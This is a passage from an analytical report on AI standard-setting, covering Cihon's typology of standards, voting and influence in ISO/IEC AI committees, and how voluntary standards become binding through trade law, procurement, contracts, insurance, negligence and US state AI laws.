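The market view is stronger for practices that pay for themselves. If the extra testing also caught faults that drive customers away, it might be worth 4 to the company that did it. Both developers would then adopt this safety practice without a reward. We therefore can't infer from a standard's "safety" label whether companies would need a reward to adopt it.

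### Cihon's typology

Cihon took the distinction between the two games from Abbott and Snidal and combined it with the one between products and processes. His "network" standards are interoperability standards. A group may need an institution to agree on one, but not to keep members using it. His "enforced" standards are externality standards, which need an institution for both. He filled the four boxes with these examples:

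| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11), shipping container sizes (ISO 668) | Quality management (ISO 9001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002), software life cycles (ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207) |
| Enforced | Paper from sustainable sources (Forest Stewardship Council), CE marking for goods sold in Europe | Environmental management (ISO 14001), functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262), safety of robots that work alongside people |

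Enforcement differs from one example to the next. Independent certifiers check the paper and the environmental management systems, while national regulators punish misuse of the CE mark. Car makers need to follow the functional safety standard to meet safety regulations and import rules.

These categories can overlap. Cihon classes information security standards as network standards because firms adopt them as good practice and their business partners recognise them. But a leak also hurts the people whose data a company holds, who are often not its customers. A standard that helps a company with its own problem may therefore still fall short of what those people need.

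Standards that address externalities can spread without a law, as they have in environmental management. By 2017, companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Companies paid for a better reputation, including with environmental regulators, and only adopters receive that benefit. The number of certificates doesn't show whether companies became cleaner, and Cihon acknowledges that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

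He infers from the lower right-hand box that safety rules for basic AI research will need a concerted effort. The further an activity is from an ordinary sale, he argues, the harder it is to get companies to adopt a standard for it without outside pressure. A customer can ask whether a car's brakes meet a safety standard and buy another car if they don't. Basic research may have no customer, and an outsider cannot inspect an experiment by looking at a product released years later. The laboratory also bears the burden of caution, while many of the benefits go to others.

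The inference is sound for precautions that burden a laboratory more than they benefit it, but weaker for those that also protect its own staff, secrets or equipment. Cihon also notes that standards bodies have spread safety rules for biological laboratories, so these bodies can influence research too.

### Agent protocols and safety practices

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using other software, and the protocols that connect them are interoperability standards for products. Anthropic released one of these, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. OpenAI and Google, two of its main rivals, announced support for it within about six months. No government had to order them to, because a model that works with more tools is worth more to its users. The International Chamber of Commerce notes that developers widely use open-source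 software to define such protocols, so a formal committee may not be involved.

A protocol can also include features that mainly protect other people. Suppose it has a field where an agent can state that it is an AI and name the company responsible for it. Websites and the public would benefit from this information. Developers would adopt the protocol's connection features without outside help, but they might leave the identification field blank if websites often blocked agents that identified themselves.

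Labels that show where a picture or video came from have a similar problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of media and technology companies, writes standards for authenticating such content. The companies gain from a common format because one program can then read all their labels. But when a platform keeps and displays the labels, some of the benefit goes to the public, and the platform may get little in return.

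AI safety practices are mostly process standards, but they differ in who gains from them. Agreeing on a shared method for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is a coordination problem, because developers and governments all benefit from comparable results. Running the test on every new model, and delaying a release when the result is bad, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that delays loses sales to its rivals, while most of the people it protects never learn of the delay. Protecting a model from theft is partly in the developer's interest, since the model was expensive to build, but the developer has less reason to pay for further security that would mainly protect the public from what a thief might do with the model.

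Companies cooperate on some of these practices. Kerry describes the Frontier Model Forum as a place where developers explore how best to carry out the voluntary commitments they made to the White House. This partly supports the market view, since the companies are working out the details themselves. But they are doing so after making promises to a government, the kind of outside pressure Cihon thought externality standards would need.

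## How a standards committee decides, and who has influence

Companies and governments that want a standard have to get a committee to agree on its wording. Committees at ISO and the IEC follow the rules in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The latest edition, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first to give both organisations a single set of procedures. It took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced to its committees in May.

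### From proposal to publication

Suppose Canada's national standards body wants SC 42 to write a standard on how companies should report serious AI incidents. It fills in a form setting out the scope and the reasons, nominates a project leader, and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's secretariat, other committees, the management of ISO and the IEC, and some outside organisations can also make proposals. A company can't propose a standard itself, so it has to persuade one of these bodies to do it.

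The national bodies that have promised to take an active part in SC 42, called participating members, then vote on the proposal, usually over 12 weeks. It needs a yes from two-thirds of those voting, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of the members who voted yes must normally name experts to do the work.

A working group of experts writes a working draft. National bodies appoint most of the experts, but they speak for themselves, so a German expert can argue for something that the German national body later votes against. The group keeps revising the draft until its members broadly agree.

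National bodies then have at least eight weeks to comment on the committee draft. The committee must respond to every comment but can reject any of them. It may go through several drafts before the chair of SC 42 finds that the participating members have reached consensus.

In a standards committee, consensus means general agreement, without "sustained opposition" to substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whose interests are concerned and whether their opposition counts as sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but can go ahead if they fail, and the opponents can then appeal. If the chair doubts that there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can be enough to proceed. Objectors therefore have a right to be heard but no veto, and decisions depend heavily on the judgement of a few officers.

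Formal voting on the text starts only after this. Every national body, whether or not it belongs to SC 42, has 12 weeks to vote on the draft international standard. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and the IEC publish it. If the committee makes technical changes, national bodies usually vote again, for six weeks, on a final draft whose technical content nobody can alter. ISO and the IEC keep any comments from this last vote for the next revision.

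A project is cancelled automatically if it does not reach the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, took about three years under the earlier rules. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020, and the standard came out in 2023.

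### How ten votes can stop a draft

A draft international standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments aren't counted.

Suppose 13 of SC 42's 49 participating members abstain and the other 36 are the only countries to vote, with 26 for the draft and 10 against. The draft fails even though 72% of the votes are in favour, more than the required two-thirds, because 28% are against, more than the permitted quarter. It would have passed with 27 for and nine against. So when only participating members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes cast.

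The result can change when other national bodies vote too:

| Participating members, for and against | Other national bodies, for and against | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 and 10 | None vote | 72% | 28% | Fails |
| 26 and 10 | 6 and 0 | 72% | 24% | Passes |
| 28 and 8 | 7 and 5 | 78% | 27% | Fails |
| 23 and 13 | 20 and 0 | 64% | 23% | Fails |

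Six votes in favor from outside the committee are enough to pass the first draft, which would otherwise fail, and five outside votes against help defeat a draft that 78% of participating members support. But a draft fails if more than a third of the participating members voting oppose it, even if it gets 20 outside votes in favor.

Abstaining also affects the result. In the first example, the draft would have passed if four of the 13 abstainers had voted for it, since 10 votes against out of 40 is exactly a quarter. The Directives advise national bodies to abstain when they have no agreement or expertise at home. The advice is sensible, but it means a smaller number of determined opponents can block a draft.

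American standards organisations have complained that European countries vote as a block in ISO and the IEC and so impose their preferences on everyone else, according to AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies. The voting rule makes it much easier for a block to stop a standard than to impose one. With 36 votes cast, ten countries can defeat a draft, but they need 17 more votes to pass one of their own. They could still win concessions before the vote by credibly threatening to vote no.

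### Where people can shape the text

By the time countries vote, the committee has already made most of its choices, starting with the scope. If Canada's proposal covers only incidents that happen after a system's release, the standard leaves out accidents inside a laboratory. The committee would need a two-thirds vote to add them later.

Definitions can matter as much as scope. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives the definition of risk as an example. The European Commission confirmed to the group that ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to the organisation, while the EU AI Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could weigh harm to people against its own profits. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition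 until JTC 21 had to consider it for use with a law.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

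The project leader, or a separate editor, turns the group's decisions into wording. Editors must follow the group's instructions, but they can still influence the result, because most people find it easier to accept a reasonable sentence than to write a better one. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001 worked for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory identified editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of them represented companies. Other committees can adopt the text these editors write. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by May 2025, eight of which were adoptions of ISO/IEC texts.

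People can also change a draft by commenting on it, but handling comments takes so much work that in 2022 SC 42 set up a group just to consider the logistics. The working group usually goes through the comments at a meeting, so someone who sends a good comment but can't attend cannot defend it. This favours people whose employers pay them to be there. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people really keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

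The convenor, who leads a working group, has a lot of say over when the group has reached consensus. Convenors serve terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. In November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, Europeans held six of the 13 convenor posts in SC 42's working groups and joint groups. Japan had two, and Australia, Canada, China, South Africa and the United States had one each. Under the rules, convenors, chairs and editors are supposed to set aside their country's position. The rules don't mention their employer's position, although a separate code of ethics applies to everyone.

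### One company in several delegations

Each national body is supposed to gather the views of its own country. But a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, since the membership fees are small for a company of that size. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and say much the same thing, which looked like consensus until it turned out that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment from someone who worked for the same company but sat in another country's delegation.

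These accounts come from JTC 21, but nothing in the Directives would prevent the same thing at SC 42. A committee can limit how many experts each country sends to a working group, but there is no similar limit on how many each company sends.

A company has less control over a formal vote, because each national committee agrees on a position that its head of delegation must follow. But Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, and a respected person who does much of the work can influence what a national committee decides. In theory, a company that persuaded ten national committees could block a draft at SC 42. The anecdotes show that companies coordinate their experts, but not that any company has blocked a draft this way.

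A country can also send many experts. China's national AI committee has 602 company members and 106 experts registered with SC 42, according to *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert in China. Those 106 are roughly one in eight of SC 42's experts. China still has only one vote, the same as Luxembourg, so having more experts helps it mainly in the working groups.

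### Observers and liaisons

A national body that doesn't want the full workload can join as an observer. Observers receive the documents, comment on drafts and attend meetings. They can't vote on proposals for new work, but they can vote on draft international standards like any other national body. A participating member can be downgraded to observer if it fails to vote, or if it misses two meetings in a row and has no experts taking part in the technical work.

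Organisations that aren't national bodies can apply for liaison status. They have to be non-profit, and two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree to admit them. The category decides what they can do:

- Category A organisations take part in the whole committee. They can propose new standards, and their experts can lead projects and working groups.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work.
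- Category C organisations join a single working group, where they can help with drafting but can't lead.

Liaison organisations cannot vote. ISO lists 26 category A liaisons for SC 42, including the World Economic Forum and several industry associations. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represent consumers and workers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, is one of three organisations in category C.

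### Why some countries do better than others

In *The New Global Rulers*, the best-known explanation of influence in these committees, Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's success depends less on its economic power than on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones, a fit they call "complementarity". ISO and the IEC account for about 85% of international product standards, so a company that loses an argument there usually has no rival body to turn to. The companies that do well hear about new work early and have a national body that can present a single position on their behalf.

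The Directives support this account. They tell national bodies to make their position clear early, and warn that raising substantial comments at meetings is counterproductive because other delegations then have no time to consult at home. The book's chapter on product standards, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, similarly finds that the procedures reward early, uncontested involvement.

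Europe is well organised to influence standards committees. Each country has one main standards body, which passes information to companies and takes an agreed position back to the committee. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations, many of them competing, and ANSI has little authority over them. American companies may therefore learn about a project late and then disagree with each other in front of the other committee members.

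Because private standards bodies keep few public records, Büthe and Mattli relied on over 200 interviews and on surveys of more than 2,000 firms. Their survey of manufacturers asked whether standard-setting would keep moving to the international level. Of the 1,195 firms that answered, 87% of the American ones and 95% of the European ones said it would. Far fewer American than European firms welcomed this trend, as one would expect if the Americans thought they were losing in international committees.

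The comparison with accounting is stronger evidence. Büthe and Mattli explain in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that the positions are reversed in finance, where the Americans have well-coordinated institutions and American interests tend to prevail. If economic power decided the outcome, the same side should win in both fields. Accounting and manufacturing also differ in other ways, and the firms' answers show how they saw the process, which may not be exactly how it went. But the theory explains both results better than the size of the two economies does.

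Büthe and Mattli's argument, which compares countries, is harder to apply to AI. The United States holds the chair and secretariat of SC 42, so it has little trouble taking part. Yet of the 11 projects whose editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020, eight had an editor from Britain, France or Germany and none had an American. Nationality may also be a poor guide to whose interests someone represents. Corporate Europe Observatory describes SC 42's American chair as a vice president at the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company, and American companies take part through European delegations. For AI, it may be just as important to compare employers as countries.

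### Who takes part in AI work

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was at a meeting. To get around this, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were on the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people:

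| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the experts found. But the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, the true share could be between 39% (if none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies) and 68% (if they all did). The count could also overstate consultants' share, because advertising their membership may bring them clients. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises theirs.

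Published membership lists from some national committees show industry majorities. In France, more than half of the AI committee comes from industry and 4% from civil society. The British committee also has an industry majority, and two of its 89 members come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry.

These figures don't show that companies vote or argue as one group. More than half of the company representatives at JTC 21 worked for European firms in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and nearly a quarter worked for American firms. A hospital supplier that buys AI from Microsoft may want strict requirements for Microsoft. The consultants' interests are harder to identify because they don't have to say publicly who is paying them.

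In its reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission accepted that industry had a majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was clearly better represented than in standards for other safety laws. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits do everything they can. The committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for a list of participants.

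### Barriers for civil society and poorer countries

Four organisations represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standard-setting. EU law gives them public funding and a right to take part, but no vote. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that collecting everyone's feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Anyone following a subject from the European committee to the international one may need to attend both.

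Some organisations are trying to gain influence in the national committees that decide how countries vote. In 2025 ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, used foundation money to train a task force of nine people from eight countries to become active in their national AI committees. ANEC still has no vote of its own, but the people it trained may now help decide how several countries vote. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were already making a difference in the working groups.

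Poorer countries have a vote but often lack the people to use it well. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, lists 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, about half of them from western Europe (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa are the only African countries among them, and none of the 25 is in the World Bank's low-income group. Zimbabwe was on the list for the previous plenary, in Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), but not for São Paulo. Sending a delegate to one meeting is much easier than following a draft for three years, but Büthe and Mattli's theory suggests that a country gains little influence unless it follows the draft.

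### Does expertise justify this influence?

The Commission's reply points to the best argument for industry's large role, which is that companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems work, which tests are practical and what would be expensive to change. Without them, a committee might write requirements that nobody could meet. Companies also pay for much of the work, so if they left, governments would have to find both the experts and the money.

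This argument works well for some questions and poorly for others. In the incident-reporting example, a developer's engineers are well placed to say how long it takes to find out why a system failed. They are less well placed to say how soon the public should be told, because their employer has an interest in delay. Lawyers who handle discrimination cases, or nurses who use a faulty system at work, also have relevant expertise that AI companies may lack.

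*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that elected governments can reasonably hand decisions to experts, as they do with central banks. It proposes judging such arrangements by whether the experts are free from undue influence, reason well and include all the relevant expertise, and whether enough remains under democratic control. It finds that the European arrangements for AI fall seriously short on transparency, inclusiveness and accountability.

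An expert on an AI committee may be employed by a company that will have to follow the standard, whereas a central banker can't work for a commercial bank at the same time and usually works towards a goal set by a legislature. Other committee members need to know who employs the expert to judge the advice properly, though the employment doesn't make the advice wrong. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Announcing employers and clients as well would take very little effort and wouldn't deprive the committee of anyone's expertise.

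## How voluntary standards become binding in practice

Governments, customers, insurers and courts can compel compliance with a standard, though the committee that wrote it cannot. They use this power in different circumstances, so the same standard can be optional for one company and practically compulsory for another.

### Trade law

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* limits the product rules that members of the World Trade Organization can adopt. Under Article 2.4, a government that wants a mandatory rule must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, if one exists or is nearly finished. The government can depart from the standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for reaching a legitimate goal, such as protecting health or national security. Article 2.5 gives governments another reason to use international standards. If a rule accords with them and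 pursues one of the goals the agreement names, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

These duties bind governments, and only another government can bring a case. A company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to complain.

Normally, a government that departs from an international standard, or has none to follow, must notify other members and consider their comments if its rule could significantly affect trade. Article 2.10 lets the government skip these steps when a problem of safety, health, the environment or national security is urgent, and notify the others once it has adopted the rule. The article only allows a faster procedure, although Cihon describes it as permission to deviate from international standards. After a serious AI accident, a government could impose a testing rule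 immediately, but if the rule differed from a relevant standard, the government would still have to rely on the exception in Article 2.4.

### The sardine dispute

A 1989 European regulation allowed companies to sell only *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish caught mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, as preserved sardines. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. In 1978, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body of two United Nations agencies, had adopted a voluntary standard covering 21 species, including both of these. The standard reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European species but lets sellers use names such as "Peruvian sardines" for the others. Peru began a WTO complaint in March 2001, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary by the US trade representative's office.

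In *European Communities – Trade Description of Sardines* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled for Peru. The European Communities had argued that only standards adopted by consensus count under the trade agreement. The Appellate Body replied that the agreement takes most of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 2 but leaves consensus out of its own definition of a standard, and that the omission appeared deliberate.

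The Europeans also argued that they had based their rule on the Codex standard because their rule, like the standard, reserved the plain name for their own fish. The judges held that a standard is the basis of a rule only if it is the rule's main component or fundamental principle. The European rule banned names that the standard expressly allowed.

The remaining issue was the exception for standards that would not achieve a regulation's goals. The judges required Peru to prove that the Codex standard could achieve the European goals of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. Peru succeeded, partly because the evidence did not establish that consumers in most European countries had always associated "sardines" with the European species alone. The two sides settled in July 2003.

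The regulation was older than the trade agreement, but the judges held that Article 2.4 covers old rules still in force. Cihon infers that a new international standard can expose existing laws to challenge. A government that neglects an AI standards committee today could therefore see its laws challenged years later under a standard that committee wrote.

### Which bodies count as international

In a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body had to decide what makes a standard international. US law allowed sellers to label tuna "dolphin-safe" only if the fishing fleet had avoided certain methods, including chasing and encircling dolphins to catch the tuna beneath them. Mexico preferred the less strict label of a regional dolphin agreement and argued that the label was an international standard.

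The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardisation, whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Membership must be open without discrimination and at every stage of the standard's development. Writing standards doesn't have to be the body's main work. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade contains no list of approved bodies, so a new organisation could qualify.

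The dolphin agreement failed the test because new members needed an invitation, as Elizabeth Trujillo explains in *The WTO Appellate Body Knocks Down U.S. "Dolphin-Safe" Tuna Labels* (American Society of International Law, 2012). The United States won this point but lost the case because its rules treated Mexican tuna less favourably.

For AI, the ruling favours ISO, the IEC and the ITU, which countries around the world can join. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify because it is a club of companies. A testing standard agreed by a few governments in an invitation-only group would probably not qualify either, however good it was. IEEE declared in 2017 that it follows the WTO's principles for international standards, but Cihon noted in 2019 that nobody had tested this in a dispute.

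The tuna case also blurred the line between voluntary and mandatory rules. Companies could sell tuna in the United States without any label, but the judges still treated the labelling law as mandatory because anyone who wanted to write "dolphin-safe" on a tin had to meet conditions that the government could enforce. A government label for "safe AI" might fall under the agreement for the same reason, even if developers did not have to use it.

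### Why trade law may not reach much of AI

The WTO's TBT Agreement covers products and the processes for making them, but not services. A robot that contains AI is clearly a product, but a chatbot that runs on a server abroad and reaches its users through a website looks more like a service. Cihon cites scholars who disagree about whether the agreement covers purely digital goods. Ko (고, 2026), a South Korean trade official, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI mixes goods with services and keeps changing, while the agreement's drafters had physical goods with fixed features in mind.

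The European Union notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade in 2021, and Locks (2023) reports that WTO members increasingly notify rules on AI, software and autonomous vehicles. A government that notifies a rule doesn't concede that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers covers every part of it. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* tests the AI Act's bans against both this agreement and the separate one on services, which is a sensible precaution while the boundary between the two is unsettled.

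The agreement applies even less to research practices, since a rule about how a laboratory contains a dangerous experiment may not relate to any product. Cihon concludes that the agreement can't spread standards for fundamental research. The same may be true of much of ISO/IEC 42001, because it concerns how an organisation manages AI in general.

Even for products, Article 2.4 applies only when a government chooses to regulate, so a country with no AI rules can ignore every AI standard without breaching it. Trade law is therefore of limited use against lax regulation, because it puts pressure only on governments whose rules depart from international standards. A government that wants rules stricter than the international standard has some protection, because a complainant must show that the standard would achieve that government's goals.

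Enforcement is also weak. Cihon, citing a 2015 WTO brochure, reports about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised by members, and six disputes. Many disagreements may be resolved in committee, so the small number of disputes doesn't prove that the agreement has little effect. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can therefore often stall it by appealing.

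### References in national law

A legislature or regulator can give a standard legal force directly by referring to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The law can make the standard compulsory, or it can treat following the standard as enough to comply while letting companies comply in other ways. The US workplace safety regulator, for example, often refers to ANSI standards and updates its rules to cite newer versions. European law mostly uses the second method, through the presumption of conformity.

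Laws often refer to standards where failures can injure people. A medical device maker in Europe can show that it meets the law by following ISO 13485 on quality management and IEC 62304 on software, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Treaties can refer to standards too. Cihon notes that the main treaty on safety at sea cites ISO product standards.

When a law refers to a standard, everyone the law covers must follow it, including those who had no part in writing the standard, but the obligation applies only within that jurisdiction. If the law cites a particular edition, companies may have to follow an outdated method until the regulator acts, and methods could become outdated quickly in AI. If the law cites whatever edition is current, a private committee can change people's legal duties by revising the standard, without a vote in any legislature.

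### Public procurement

A government can also require a standard when it buys goods or services. Cihon explains that a US Department of Defense manager who wants suppliers to follow a standard cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and uses it to judge the supplier's work. Managers decide which standards to use and can drop parts that don't suit the project. EU member states have less choice, because their procurement must draw on European or international standards where these exist.

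Procurement can cover subjects that trade law leaves out. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade exempts the specifications governments write for their own purchases. These fall under a separate, optional procurement agreement, which encourages its members to use international standards. A defence ministry could therefore require safety practices during a model's development, even if they didn't visibly affect the finished product.

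A standard required in a government contract binds only suppliers that want the contract, and usually only for the work they do under it. A developer might build a separate version for the government and change nothing elsewhere. A ministry may also care more about speed or fewer restrictions than about a safety standard.

### Customers' contracts and certification

Private customers can write the same kind of clause. Multinationals often require contractors to follow international standards, partly so that their supply chains work together and because their own customers expect it. A bank that buys an AI system might require its supplier to follow ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, and the supplier might require the same of the company that hosts the system. If either company fails to comply, its customer can end the contract or claim damages.

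Contracts can apply across borders without a treaty, but they protect only the parties that sign them. If a bank's system wrongly rejects loan applicants, they usually can't sue the supplier for breaking its contract with the bank. The bank can also overlook the breach because replacing the system would cost too much.

Most customers can't inspect a supplier's working practices themselves, so they may ask for certification. The certifier audits the supplier and can withdraw the certificate if the supplier fails a later audit. The supplier must keep the certificate only if a law or contract requires it, but it may lose sales without one even if neither does.

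A company is free to ignore a voluntary standard, but declaring that it follows one can create a duty to do so, because consumer protection laws in many countries forbid misleading claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely advertises that it conforms to a standard.

### Insurance

An insurer can reward companies for following a standard by charging them less. Suppose a software company has a 2% chance each year of facing a $10 million claim, so the insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year. If following a standard cuts the chance to 1.5%, the expected cost falls to $150,000, and the insurer could lower the premium by up to $50,000. A company that can meet the standard for $30,000 a year then has a reason to do so if its premium falls by more than that.

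Cihon lists lower insurance premiums among companies' incentives to adopt standards. But an insurer needs evidence that a standard reduces claims before it can offer a discount, and there is little such evidence for new AI systems.

The discount also reflects only the losses the insurer would have to pay. If a policy covers damage up to $100 million, the insurer saves the same amount whether a standard prevents a $100 million accident or a $10 billion disaster. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents than to the catastrophes that most worry AI safety advocates. It also gives companies no reason to prevent harm for which they would not be liable.

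### Negligence

A court can use a standard against a company that never agreed to follow it. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Since "reasonable" is vague, lawyers on both sides look for evidence of what careful companies do, and a published standard is a convenient source.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool fails to flag a heart attack, and the patient shows that its developer skipped a test described in a well-known standard. The developer would have to explain why a careful company might skip it. If it had run the test, the standard would help its defence. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that following standards can give companies some protection, but not necessarily enough to clear one that has caused harm. In medical cases, expert witnesses help the court decide what was reasonable.

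US courts have long held that following common practice does not by itself prove reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court found the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI developer could follow every published standard and still lose a negligence case if a judge or jury thought an obvious safeguard was missing.

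Negligence law can therefore reach further than a contract, but it works only after someone has been hurt and can trace the harm to the company. Tracing the harm may be difficult if a criminal used a model as one of several tools. The threat of a lawsuit is also a poor deterrent against a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company owns.

### US state AI laws

Several American states have used standards in AI laws, with quite different effects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

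The law requires developers to explain their approach but doesn't name any standard they must follow. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own methods. But once a developer writes that it follows a standard, it must do so, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can still amend its framework if it publishes material changes and gives its reasons.

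New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and from 2028 Illinois also requires annual independent audits. Auditors need something to measure against. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards, but no comparable standard exists for how much testing a frontier model needs or how low its risks must be.

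Without a recognised standard, auditors can most easily check whether a developer did what its own framework promised. Suppose one developer promises two weeks of testing before each release and does three, while another promises six weeks and does five. The first would pass and the second would fail, even though the second tested for longer. Such audits would catch broken promises, but they could also encourage developers to promise less. A recognised standard would give auditors a common minimum, and whoever wrote it would have considerable influence over what the Illinois law requires in practice.

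Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, following a standard can help a company defend itself. The law bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised AI risk framework. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could argue that it qualifies. This protection still stands, but it is modest, because companies that discover a violation through testing or outside feedback have a defence without following any framework, and careful companies have little to fear from a law limited to intentional misuse.

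Colorado's 2024 AI Act originally went further. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. It named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging a company's risk management. A company had a defence against the attorney general if it followed one of them and found and fixed the violation itself.

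A standard that gets its legal force from a statute can lose it when legislators change the statute. Colorado's legislature first postponed the act and then, in 2026, replaced it with a narrower law focused on telling people about automated decisions. The new law appears to drop the general duty of care and the defence for companies that followed the standards. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for legal protection in Colorado would have lost most of that benefit before it could use it.

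### Whether any of this binds frontier developers

Many of these channels depend on a buyer with enough leverage to insist on compliance. A car maker can dictate terms to a small supplier that would fail without its orders. Frontier AI developers sell to millions of individuals and many companies, few of which are important enough to set conditions. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a customer who leaves one also has limited alternatives. On this view, procurement and contract clauses will influence the small companies that build on frontier models much more than the developers themselves.

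A standard lets many small buyers ask for the same thing without having to organise. Suppose a developer has 1,000 corporate customers of equal size. If each sends its own list of security demands, ignoring any one list puts only 0.1% of the developer's corporate revenue at risk. If 300 customers ask for the same certificate, refusing could cost it 30%.

Pressure from customers works best for standards that protect the customers themselves, such as those on data security. Customers have less reason to ask how a developer protects other people from misuse, and hardly any reason to ask about a model the developer uses only internally.

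For those subjects, legislation and liability matter more. It helps that there are few frontier developers, because a regulator can keep track of a handful of large companies much more easily than thousands of small ones, and a law in one important market can cover most of them. Cihon also notes that multinationals may find it cheaper to follow one country's rule everywhere, and may then want their foreign rivals to face it too. His example is the chemical company DuPont, which lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. An AI developer could do the same, or it could decide that lobbying to repeal the law at home would be cheaper.

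## The European Union's AI Act as a test case

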